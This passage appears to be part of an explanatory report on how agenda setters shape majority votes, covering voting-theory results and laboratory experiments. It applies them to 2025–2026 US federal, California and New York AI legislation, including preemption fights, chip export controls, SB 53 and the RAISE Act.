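With one round left, the setter proposes her favorite among the policies that would beat the default. With three rounds left and z as the default, she proposes y. The voters know that the remaining two rounds will lead to w if y passes and to x if it fails. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y, even though Voter 1 ranks y last. The same two voters then approve x and finally w. The same sequence would have worked on sincere voters, but these voters approve each step because they can see where it leads.

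The three voters would all be better off if they agreed to reject every proposal and keep z. But Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to z, so the voters can't trust each other to reject y in the last round. Because everyone expects this, the agreement fails in the earlier rounds too. A disciplined voting bloc might keep to the agreement, and Ali and colleagues leave open how much blocs would weaken the setter.

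Ali and colleagues call a set of choices manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favorite, there is another policy that both she and a majority prefer. They proved that, with enough rounds, the setter gets her favorite from every possible default if and only if the choices are manipulable. If the list of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, the number of policies minus one is always enough rounds.

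If the condition fails, the setter can get stuck. Suppose majorities now prefer x to both z and w. Starting from z, the setter can get x but nothing better. A binding list could still help her if a majority also preferred w to y, because she could schedule w first and threaten y if w lost. Without a binding list, voters know she would propose x after a defeat, since she prefers x to y, so they don't believe the threat and reject w.

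### Bundling, side payments and deadlines

When the options lie on a single line, extra rounds of voting don't help the chair. Once the strict chair of the five-member body has moved the default from 4 to 6, the chair wants to go higher but Members 1, 3 and 5 don't, so no further proposal suits both the chair and a majority.

When a package covers three or more issues, the chair can almost always find a change that she and a majority both prefer to the current policy. Ali and colleagues proved this for voters who judge packages by distance from their ideal points, as long as no four ideal points, including the chair's, lie in the same plane (with more than three issues, the condition applies to every three of them). At any policy other than her ideal point, the chair barely minds moving in certain directions, and with three issues a majority will want to move in one of them. She proposes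 a small move in that direction combined with an even smaller one toward her ideal point, so that she and the majority both gain. By repeating this, she can get as close as she likes to her ideal point on every issue.

Two issues aren't enough if the setter's views lie outside the range of the voters' views, so she gains from adding a third, even if existing law on that issue is already exactly what she wants. The usual explanation for bundling is that it attaches an unpopular item to something members must pass, as when House leaders put a ban on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. In the model, bundling also helps her by creating new trades, even when voters mostly agree with each other and she is an outlier.

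The effect is even stronger when the votes divide money. Suppose that members A, B and C will each get $30 million for local projects under the default, and the chair wants the whole $90 million for something else. In the last round, the chair can offer A and B $31 million each and C nothing, and A and B will accept. With two rounds left, members know that refusal leads to that split, so the chair can win over A and C with a deal that ends with $32 million for A, nothing for B and $1 million for C. With three rounds left, refusal leads to that second deal, so B and C will accept one that ends with nothing for A, $1 million for B and $2 million for C, which leaves the chair with $87 million.

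Ali and colleagues showed that three rounds are enough for this under any voting rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. A five-member body that requires four votes would need five rounds. The method fails under unanimity because the chair can no longer take from one member with the consent of the others.

A deadline matters because it makes the last offer final. If members can always reopen the question, the setter in the four-policy example gets only y. Voters know that x would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w, so they refuse to go beyond y. Ali and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong and by Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann. Ali and colleagues then prove that a setter never does worse with a single round than with unlimited reconsideration, and often does best with several rounds and a fixed end. A setter may therefore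 gain from inventing a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or attaching the matter to a bill that must pass by a certain date.

These results describe the most a setter could get, because they assume that she knows every voter's preferences and that nobody else can make a proposal. Real setters often know less, as Oregon's school boards did. Still, the theory shows that seeing agenda control coming does not necessarily protect experienced legislators from it.

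### Amendment and successive voting

The examples so far mostly use the amendment procedure, which compares options two at a time and carries the winner forward. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (Yang, 2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Switzerland among the countries that use it. The Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Iceland use the successive procedure, in which members vote yes or no on each option in turn and the first to get a majority wins. A sincere voter votes yes on an option only if they prefer it to every option still to come.

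The two procedures can give different results even when the opinions and the voting order are the same. If everyone in the three-group legislature votes sincerely in the order L, V, P, the amendment procedure produces P. Under the successive procedure, L fails because only the licensing group votes for it, while the other two groups each prefer a later option. V then passes with the votes of the licensing and voluntary groups.

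An option that would beat every rival one-on-one always wins under the amendment procedure, but it can lose under the successive procedure if it comes up too early. Suppose the five-member body must choose among 2, 5 and 7 on its scale of strictness. If the chair calls 5 first, only Member 5 votes for it, because Members 1 and 3 prefer 2 and Members 7 and 9 prefer 7. The body then adopts 7 over 2 by three votes to two. Option 5 would have won if the chair had called it last, or if Members 1 and 3 had voted strategically for it to prevent 7.

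Earlier theorists had shown that the successive procedure is more open to agenda control than the amendment procedure. Any option that can win under the amendment procedure in some order can also win under the successive procedure in some order, but some options can win only under the successive procedure. Ali and colleagues found that when the setter chooses proposals as she goes, she gets the same result under either procedure.

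Yang studied a different kind of manipulation, in which someone adds or removes options or voters to produce a particular winner. He asked how hard it is to calculate which ones to add or remove. For options, the calculation is easy under the amendment procedure but hard under the successive procedure, in the technical sense that computer scientists know of no method that stays fast in every case as the problem grows. For voters, it is generally hard under both. Yang also points out that an option that comes first under the amendment procedure can't benefit from new rivals, because it has to beat every one of them.

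The successive procedure thus makes it easier to manipulate the order but harder to calculate which options to put on the list. That difficulty probably offers little protection in practice. As Yang acknowledges, researchers have often solved problems of this kind quickly on realistic examples. A committee with six options has only 720 possible orders, and an ordinary computer can check them all instantly. A manipulative chair will find it harder to learn what the members want.

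### What happens in real committees

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) draws on a vote in a large flying club to which Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged. The club was going to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about the rest. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda and designed one to favor the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

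One meeting can't show what a different agenda would have produced, so they also ran laboratory committees that eliminated options in stages. They concluded that controlling the agenda alone could control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances," but that nobody yet knew how wide the range was.

Members of those early laboratory committees had little chance to talk, and several theories implied that conversation would weaken the agenda's influence. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) tested this in *Communication and Agenda Influence* with a new design meant to encourage discussion, and found that the agenda was still a predominant factor in the final choice.

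*Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) tested a closed rule. Business students in groups of five had to choose a point on a plane. Each student was assigned an ideal point and earned credit toward their course grade if the group's choice was close to it. In some committees anyone could propose amendments, while in others only one member, the "convener," could make proposals, though a majority still had to approve them. If a committee agreed on nothing, the result was a distant point that was terrible for everyone.

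Committees with free amendment ended an average of about two units from the point that theory predicted, which was one member's ideal point. When only the convener could make proposals, and the convener's ideal point was 131 units from the predicted one, the average result moved about 50 units. One of these eight committees didn't move at all, while another moved most of the way to the convener's ideal point. The proposal monopoly clearly mattered, but conveners got much less than they should have from a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The default was so bad that a majority should have accepted such an offer even at the convener's ideal point. Conveners probably got less because the rules let them try again after a defeat, so the other members could hold out for something better.

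Someone who controls when voting stops can affect the result even without controlling the proposals. *Stopping rules for majority voting* (Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 245 people in groups of five, where a computer picked a random member to make each proposal. Some groups stopped when a majority voted to adjourn, some after 15 minutes, and some when the chair decided. The chair was always the member whose preference was furthest from the point that majority rule favored.

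Chairs who controlled adjournment got better results for themselves, and voting in their groups could last more than three times as many rounds. But chairs who kept their groups voting longest did no better than those who stopped sooner. This only partly fits the theory, because chairs didn't benefit from wearing people down.

Agenda control has less influence when members can propose what they like and nobody controls how the voting ends. Dougherty and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Morris Fiorina and Plott in which groups could amend proposals freely. The groups ended at or near the unbeatable point when there was one. They still finished surprisingly close to the same place when Fiorina and Plott changed the ideal points so that no point was unbeatable. Under McKelvey's theorem, they could have ended almost anywhere, but they had no chair steering them.

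One explanation is that strategic voters rule out extreme results. Jan Sauermann (2021) argues in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions* that this explanation is incomplete because its model of voters' motives is too narrow, and that people also care about how others fare. If so, a proposal that is good for a bare majority and terrible for everyone else may fail even though the usual theory predicts that it will pass.

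Concern for others can also give a chair power that purely selfish members would not. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, put 225 people into three-person committees that voted on three separate proposals. Each proposal gave one member six points and cost each of the others two. Selfish members who looked ahead would reject all three, so the order shouldn't matter. In fact, people voted for each other's proposals in the hope of getting support in return, and early proposals benefited most because more members still had something to gain. (Storable votes, which let members save votes for what they care about most, serve a similar purpose without relying on trust.)

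Chairs put their own proposal first 61% of the time, and did so more often as the experiment went on. When votes were public and a chair had chosen the order, members supported a proposal that would lose them points 75% of the time if it came first, 51% if it came second and 28% if it came last. Under a secret ballot, those figures fell to 45%, 32% and 20%. Members whose proposals came last punished the chair by voting against the chair's proposal, mostly when the ballot was secret and the chair couldn't tell who had done it. The punishment was too weak to stop chairs from putting their own proposals first.

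## Who decides which AI bills the US Congress votes on?

The laboratory committees had one chair each, but a bill in Congress has to get past several agenda setters in turn, and nearly any of them can stop or at least delay it.

### The path to a vote

A new bill first goes to a committee. In the House, the Speaker chooses which one, and may send parts of the bill to several. In the Senate, it normally goes to the one committee that covers most of its subject. AI is hard to place because, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group noted in its 2024 roadmap, it doesn't fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. Sponsors can take advantage of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, while the House Energy and Commerce Committee oversees the Department of Commerce. A House member who proposes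 putting a new AI regulator in that department is therefore more or less choosing which chair will judge the bill.

The chair then decides whether to hold a markup, the session in which a committee amends and approves a bill. Most bills never get one. The chair also usually picks the text that members start from.

In the House, a bill that clears committee still needs a place on the floor schedule, which the majority party's leaders control. The eleven AI bills were stuck at this stage in September. For major bills, the Rules Committee, whose majority members are picked by the Speaker, then writes a rule that sets which amendments members may offer. The full House has to approve each rule, but members of the majority usually vote for their leaders' rules even when they dislike the bill. Leaders can also use a faster procedure that allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds vote.

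In the Senate, the majority leader controls the schedule. By custom, the presiding officer calls on the leader before anyone else, so the leader can bring up a bill or fill the available amendment slots first. The leader can also bring a bill to the floor without a committee's approval, so a hostile committee chair is less of an obstacle than in the House.

The quickest way to pass a bill in the Senate is by unanimous consent, which is how the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act. If even one senator objects, the bill needs floor time, and opponents can filibuster it by prolonging debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. The final vote takes only a simple majority, but few contested bills get that far without those 60 votes. The outcome therefore often depends on a senator other than the median. For example, if existing law set no limits on AI and the senators were lined up from the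 strictest on AI to the most lenient, a new limit would have to satisfy the 60th senator in line. The president can still veto a bill that Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

Congress can avoid the filibuster by passing a budget bill through a special procedure called reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's Byrd Rule restricts provisions in these bills that are mainly about something other than the budget. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply with the rule.

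### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws into a reconciliation bill that also cut taxes and health spending. The House passed the bill 215 to 214, with no separate floor vote on the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her voting no would have defeated the bill, though party leaders might have found another vote.

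A stand-alone ban would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats. Putting the moratorium in the budget bill avoided that requirement but made it subject to the Byrd Rule, which limits such bills to budget matters. A plain ban on state laws has little to do with the federal budget. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, explains that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around this by requiring states to observe a "temporary pause" on regulating AI if they wanted additional federal money for broadband. The parliamentarian accepted his version.

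The rewrite solved the procedural problem but made the political one worse. Axios reported that some Republican senators, who already valued their states' AI laws, now also worried about popular internet grants. The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that the text held the whole $42 billion broadband program hostage. In her statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she also said that she and other Democrats on the committee had asked for a markup on June 11. They didn't get one, so the committee never voted on its chair's text.

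Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, feared it would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws. She then abandoned the deal during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments, and joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in proposing to delete the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, and the House accepted the Senate's version two days later by 218 to 214.

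### Was bundling the reason it got so far?

Cruz himself voted to delete the moratorium, so the 99 votes for deletion don't establish that almost everyone in Congress opposed it or that only bundling had kept it alive. According to Axios, he had suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no tally, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. By then his deal had fallen through and defeat looked certain, so his allies had little to gain by going on record in support of the provision.

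Deleting the moratorium required 51 votes. If all 47 Democrats wanted to delete it, they needed four Republicans, and Blackburn and Collins were already sponsoring the amendment. The vote is good evidence that the moratorium lacked a majority by the morning of July 1, but weak evidence of how many senators had opposed it a week earlier. Nobody can know whether the five-year version would have survived if Blackburn had stuck to the deal.

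The case isn't a clean test of bundling either, because the House and Senate have different members and considered different texts. A separate House vote on the moratorium in May would have been a clean test. Greene's remark suggests that bundling won the moratorium at least one vote in the House, which could have been decisive because the bill passed by one vote. But some Republicans who favored the moratorium may have opposed the bill because they disliked other parts of the budget.

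Bundling a provision into a larger bill works only if opponents can't remove it. House members had to accept or reject the budget bill whole. In the Senate, reconciliation bills are open to a long series of amendments, so opponents could remove the moratorium alone. When the bill came back to the House, members who wanted the moratorium had to accept or reject the bill without it, and nearly all the Republicans among them accepted.

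### Preemption after the moratorium

The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters soon looked for another bill to add it to. Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on it, and in September 2025 Cruz released a "light-touch" plan for regulating AI that could also override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

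In November, supporters tried to add the provision to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so it attracts measures that might not pass alone. President Trump endorsed the attempt. Senator Markey wrote to fellow Democrats that big technology companies were trying to sneak the provision in at the last minute (Senator Markey's office, 2025). A group of House members sent a letter of objection to the leaders of both parties in both chambers (Representative Matsui's office, 2025).

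Congress left preemption out of the final defense bill. Democrats wouldn't support preemption, and its critics included Blackburn and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. The Democrats' refusal mattered far more in November than it had in June because senators can filibuster a defense bill but not a reconciliation bill.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to draft a recommendation for a national framework to replace the differing state laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but this order made inaction by Congress somewhat worse for opponents of preemption, who had won twice by keeping things as they were. If Congress did nothing, states would now have to defend their laws against federal lawsuits.

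The next big proposal offered opponents safety requirements for AI developers in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Violating the draft's safety requirements could cost them up to $1 million a day.

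This is also bundling, but it is more open, because a member who wanted safety duties and disliked preemption could see the trade. Safety groups thought it was a bad trade. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms. By December Trahan was backing the FRONTIER Act, which leaves stronger state laws in place.

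### No markup before the election

In September 2026, preemption was still part of the main Senate negotiation. Stan (2026) (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) relayed a Reuters account of the talks between Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws and required companies to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

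Cruz had already canceled a markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Cantwell, who would normally speak for the committee's Democrats, was not one of the three senators running the talks, and she aired her concerns on social media (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By September 29 the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would take no action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated, and that without bipartisan agreement any markup would have to wait until the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. In October Cantwell released her own framework, which gives the federal government a role in testing models (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role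 in AI safety framework*).

A chair doesn't need the other party's permission to hold a markup, and Republicans had a majority on the committee. But a bill without Democratic support could not get 60 votes on the floor, so approving one in committee might have achieved little. The filibuster can therefore stop a bill months before anyone uses it, much as the final veto changed earlier votes in the five-member body. It is hard to say how much Cruz's own gatekeeping mattered, because he may have held back a bill that 60 senators would have accepted, or no such bill may have existed.

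That same Tuesday, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, tried to bypass the committee stage by asking the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. According to Warner's office, Cruz objected, which was enough to block the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two other Warner bills did pass the Senate, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. The objection doesn't show what other senators thought of the AI bill. It succeeded because overcoming it would have taken floor time, which only Thune could have provided, and the Senate was about to leave for the campaign.

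The minority party can also block bills in the Senate. In 2026 Senate Democrats stopped a data center bill that the House had passed.

### Chip controls in the defense bill

Limits on selling AI chips to China have advanced further than any of these bills, as part of the next defense bill. The main measure is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana has championed. For at least 18 months, it would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling China any chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Current rules let the government approve sales of the previous generation of chips case by case.

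Drafters added the act to the defense bill in July 2026. Nvidia and its competitor AMD then lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the act, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief lawyer, Tim Teter, ran a $10 million campaign for chip sales to China and spoke with officials several times a day. The companies had some reason for optimism. A year earlier, the Senate's version of the defense bill gave American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but negotiators dropped that measure from the final text.

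In November, however, a national-security scandal broke around Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia for decades. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that two House committees interviewed him on December 1 and that he was due before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. On the day of that hearing, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three export-control bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). On December 9, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the controls were on a fast track, but they were not yet law.

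Scott's role shows that committee chairs still have influence over measures attached to a must-pass bill. The Banking Committee doesn't write the defense bill, but it handles export controls, and leaders waited for its chair. Preemption had failed to get into the same annual bill a year earlier because too many people whose votes or consent it needed opposed it. Attaching a measure to the defense bill can help it pass when floor time is short, but probably can't overcome determined opponents in the negotiations.

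Putting the chip controls in the defense bill also makes them harder for Trump to block. He could veto a separate chip bill without much political damage, but to stop these controls he would have to reject the whole defense bill. Marketplace concluded that he might have no choice but to bargain.

How much the scandal mattered is less clear. The Business Times credits the bipartisan criticism of Huang and Nvidia with pushing lawmakers to back the package, but also notes that the bills had been in the works for months. Public attention may have created a majority, or it may have helped an existing majority overcome the last person blocking it.

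The defense bill has attracted provisions that help AI companies as well as ones that limit them. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Such exemptions matter to the debate about pausing AI because antitrust law can discourage competitors from agreeing to slow down together.

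### Four bills with different defaults

Members have also proposed broader bills on frontier AI (the most capable models and the companies that build them). If these don't pass before January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under different committee chairs. The news site Transformer compared three of the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further.

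| Bill | Proposer | Likely committee | Can a company release a new model if the regulator does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | House Energy and Commerce | Probably yes |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Senate Commerce | No, if the model is advanced |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | The Commerce committee of whichever chamber takes it up | Probably yes |
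| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | Unclear, since several could claim it | No, if the model is superintelligent or has listed "precursor" traits |

The committees are guesses based on subject matter, and they matter less than the defaults. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and its regulator would have to act to stop a model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given how fast the models are improving. Until then, the default would remain close to existing law.

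The Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Separated from the larger bill, this ban might win votes from members who would never support a new department or a general pause. Two Democratic senators who had no part in Casar's proposal, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, have also raised the possibility of such a ban.

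### A new committee for AI?

Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will choose the next Speaker, Senate majority leader and committee chairs. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who has challenged Nvidia's influence over chip policy, to lead Banking. Some Democrats also want to create a committee for AI.

In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, saying that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology (Keith, 2026). In a statement, Senator Gallego's office proposed a similar committee to examine national security, jobs, children's safety and energy, among other subjects. The idea then became an issue in the contest for Senate leader between Chuck Schumer of New York and Van Hollen. In a letter to both candidates, published on November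 19, Senator Hickenlooper argued that the Senate was acting too slowly and should consider a select committee with real power and resources (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a debate among Senate Democrats over how to set limits on AI quickly.

Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports his argument that, because AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, one body should bring the different problems together and develop bipartisan legislation. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on science, and to give existing committees more power to oversee the industry.

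The existing chairs could lose jurisdiction to a new committee. They can object that their committees already have the staff and legal expertise, that export controls and child safety have little in common beyond the technology, and that a new committee would spend its first months hiring people and arguing about its powers. Hickenlooper seems to have expected this, since he wrote that a select committee could "complement" the others. Schumer's answer also favored the chairs. His spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months working with incoming Democratic chairs on an AI agenda that would be ready in January.

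The new committee's effect would depend largely on whether it could send bills to the floor. Some select committees can, such as the Senate's on intelligence, while others only investigate. An investigative committee could draw attention to AI but wouldn't reduce anyone's existing power to block bills. A committee that could approve bills would let sponsors bypass a hostile chair. But if AI bills also had to pass through an existing committee, the new one would add another place to block them. Both chambers would have to agree to create a joint committee, and joint committees generally can't approve legislation.

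Schumer has worked outside the committee system before. In 2023, as majority leader, he organized private forums where senators heard from AI experts and company leaders. The forums led to the 2024 roadmap of priorities for committees to turn into bills. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected at the time, and in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) they argued again that working behind closed doors had been a serious mistake. Their objection also applies to a leader who settles the agenda privately with a few committee chairs. That leader may move faster than a new committee would, but outsiders will find it harder to learn which proposals the group rejected and why.

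Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Van Hollen had also wanted to change how the filibuster works. Under the present rules, Democrats' 56 seats will let them schedule any AI bill they like in the Senate, but they will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

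## Who can put AI rules forward in US states and the European Union?

States kept passing AI laws while Congress argued over whether to override them. Any state legislator can introduce a bill, and in California private groups can also put a proposed law directly to the voters. Having many proposers doesn't guarantee many laws, because a committee or governor may still be able to stop or rewrite each proposal. In the European Union, nearly every law has to start as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

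### California's suspense file

The appropriations committees of California's two chambers place bills that would cost the state at least $50,000 in the Senate or $150,000 in the Assembly in a "suspense file." Twice a year, lawmakers decide in private which of these bills will move on, and each committee then announces the decisions in a rapid public hearing. In May 2026, the committees blocked 90 of 332 bills in the Senate and 169 of 637 in the Assembly, according to CalMatters (2026). One of the blocked bills would have created a special electricity rate for data centers.

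The file lets lawmakers weigh expensive bills against each other instead of considering each one separately. It also spares them from voting against bills. CalMatters (2025) found that of the 2,403 bills that died in the two-year session ending in 2024, only 25 died because a majority voted no. Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of the Assembly committee, recalled other chairs suggesting that she kill bills they hadn't managed to kill themselves. She disputes that the process is secretive, since anyone can read the committee's cost estimates and comment on them. But a cost estimate doesn't show why a bill died. After Assemblymember Corey Jackson's child tax credit bill died in the file, a reporter asked him who was responsible, and he replied that members often don't know.

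The governor may also have some influence at this stage. In 2024, several Democrats accused Governor Gavin Newsom's administration of inflating cost estimates to kill health bills it disliked, but the administration denied this.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. On August 15, 2024, it was on the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, which held 315 bills according to the chair, Buffy Wicks (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations*, 2024). The committee passed the bill with amendments. Only one of the changes, the removal of a planned new state agency, had much to do with the state's budget. The others dropped criminal penalties for lying about safety and limited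 the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

The Assembly then passed the bill by 49 to 15, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, but it hasn't done so for more than forty years.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in risky settings. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill.

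The five-member body from earlier shows why the timing matters. Suppose it is a legislature that can amend freely, the default of 0 means no law, and a governor with an ideal point of 2 can veto the result. The governor will sign anything up to 4, because 4 is as far from 2 as the default is. If the legislators know this, they will pass something just below 4. If they don't, they may pass a bill at their median of 5, which the governor will veto, leaving them with no law.

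Wiener and the governor's office did negotiate the next bill, SB 53. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study how California should regulate frontier AI, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their June 2025 report. He narrowed the bill in early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts and also described the vetoed bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as signed |
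|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offenses | $10 million | $1 million |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that spend over $100 million training a model | Those with over $100 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
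| Who can update which developers the law covers | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department |

The signed law still requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and requires all frontier developers to report serious incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers.

There is good evidence that the governor influenced the final cuts. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the cuts came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration and others (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). It is harder to say how much the veto threat alone contributed. The committee's staff wrote that the cuts addressed "opposition concerns," and the opponents included the state's Chamber of Commerce and several technology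 associations. Wiener might have made some of the same concessions to win votes.

Newsom's veto message was a poor guide to what he would sign. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the biggest models, but SB 53 also applies mainly to models that take enormous computing power to train, and its strictest duties apply only to big companies. The final bill also dropped the audits that an earlier version had included to carry out a recommendation from the governor's own experts. Newsom later signed a separate law that sets up independent organizations to assess AI systems, but companies don't have to use them, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

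By the time other legislators saw the deal, they could in principle still offer amendments, but in practice they faced something close to a closed rule, which bars amendments. Wiener amended the bill on September 5, the committee approved it on September 11, and the Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7. The Senate agreed on September 13 by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and the legislature then finished for the year. The committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

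### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

In New York, the governor can have even more influence over what a law says. The state legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Those margins were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December. If she had not signed the bill by the end of the year, it would have died without a veto that legislators could override.

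Hochul used a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor agrees to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill that changes it. She reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. City & State New York (2025) reported that she treated her rewrite as a best offer and that legislators at first refused it.

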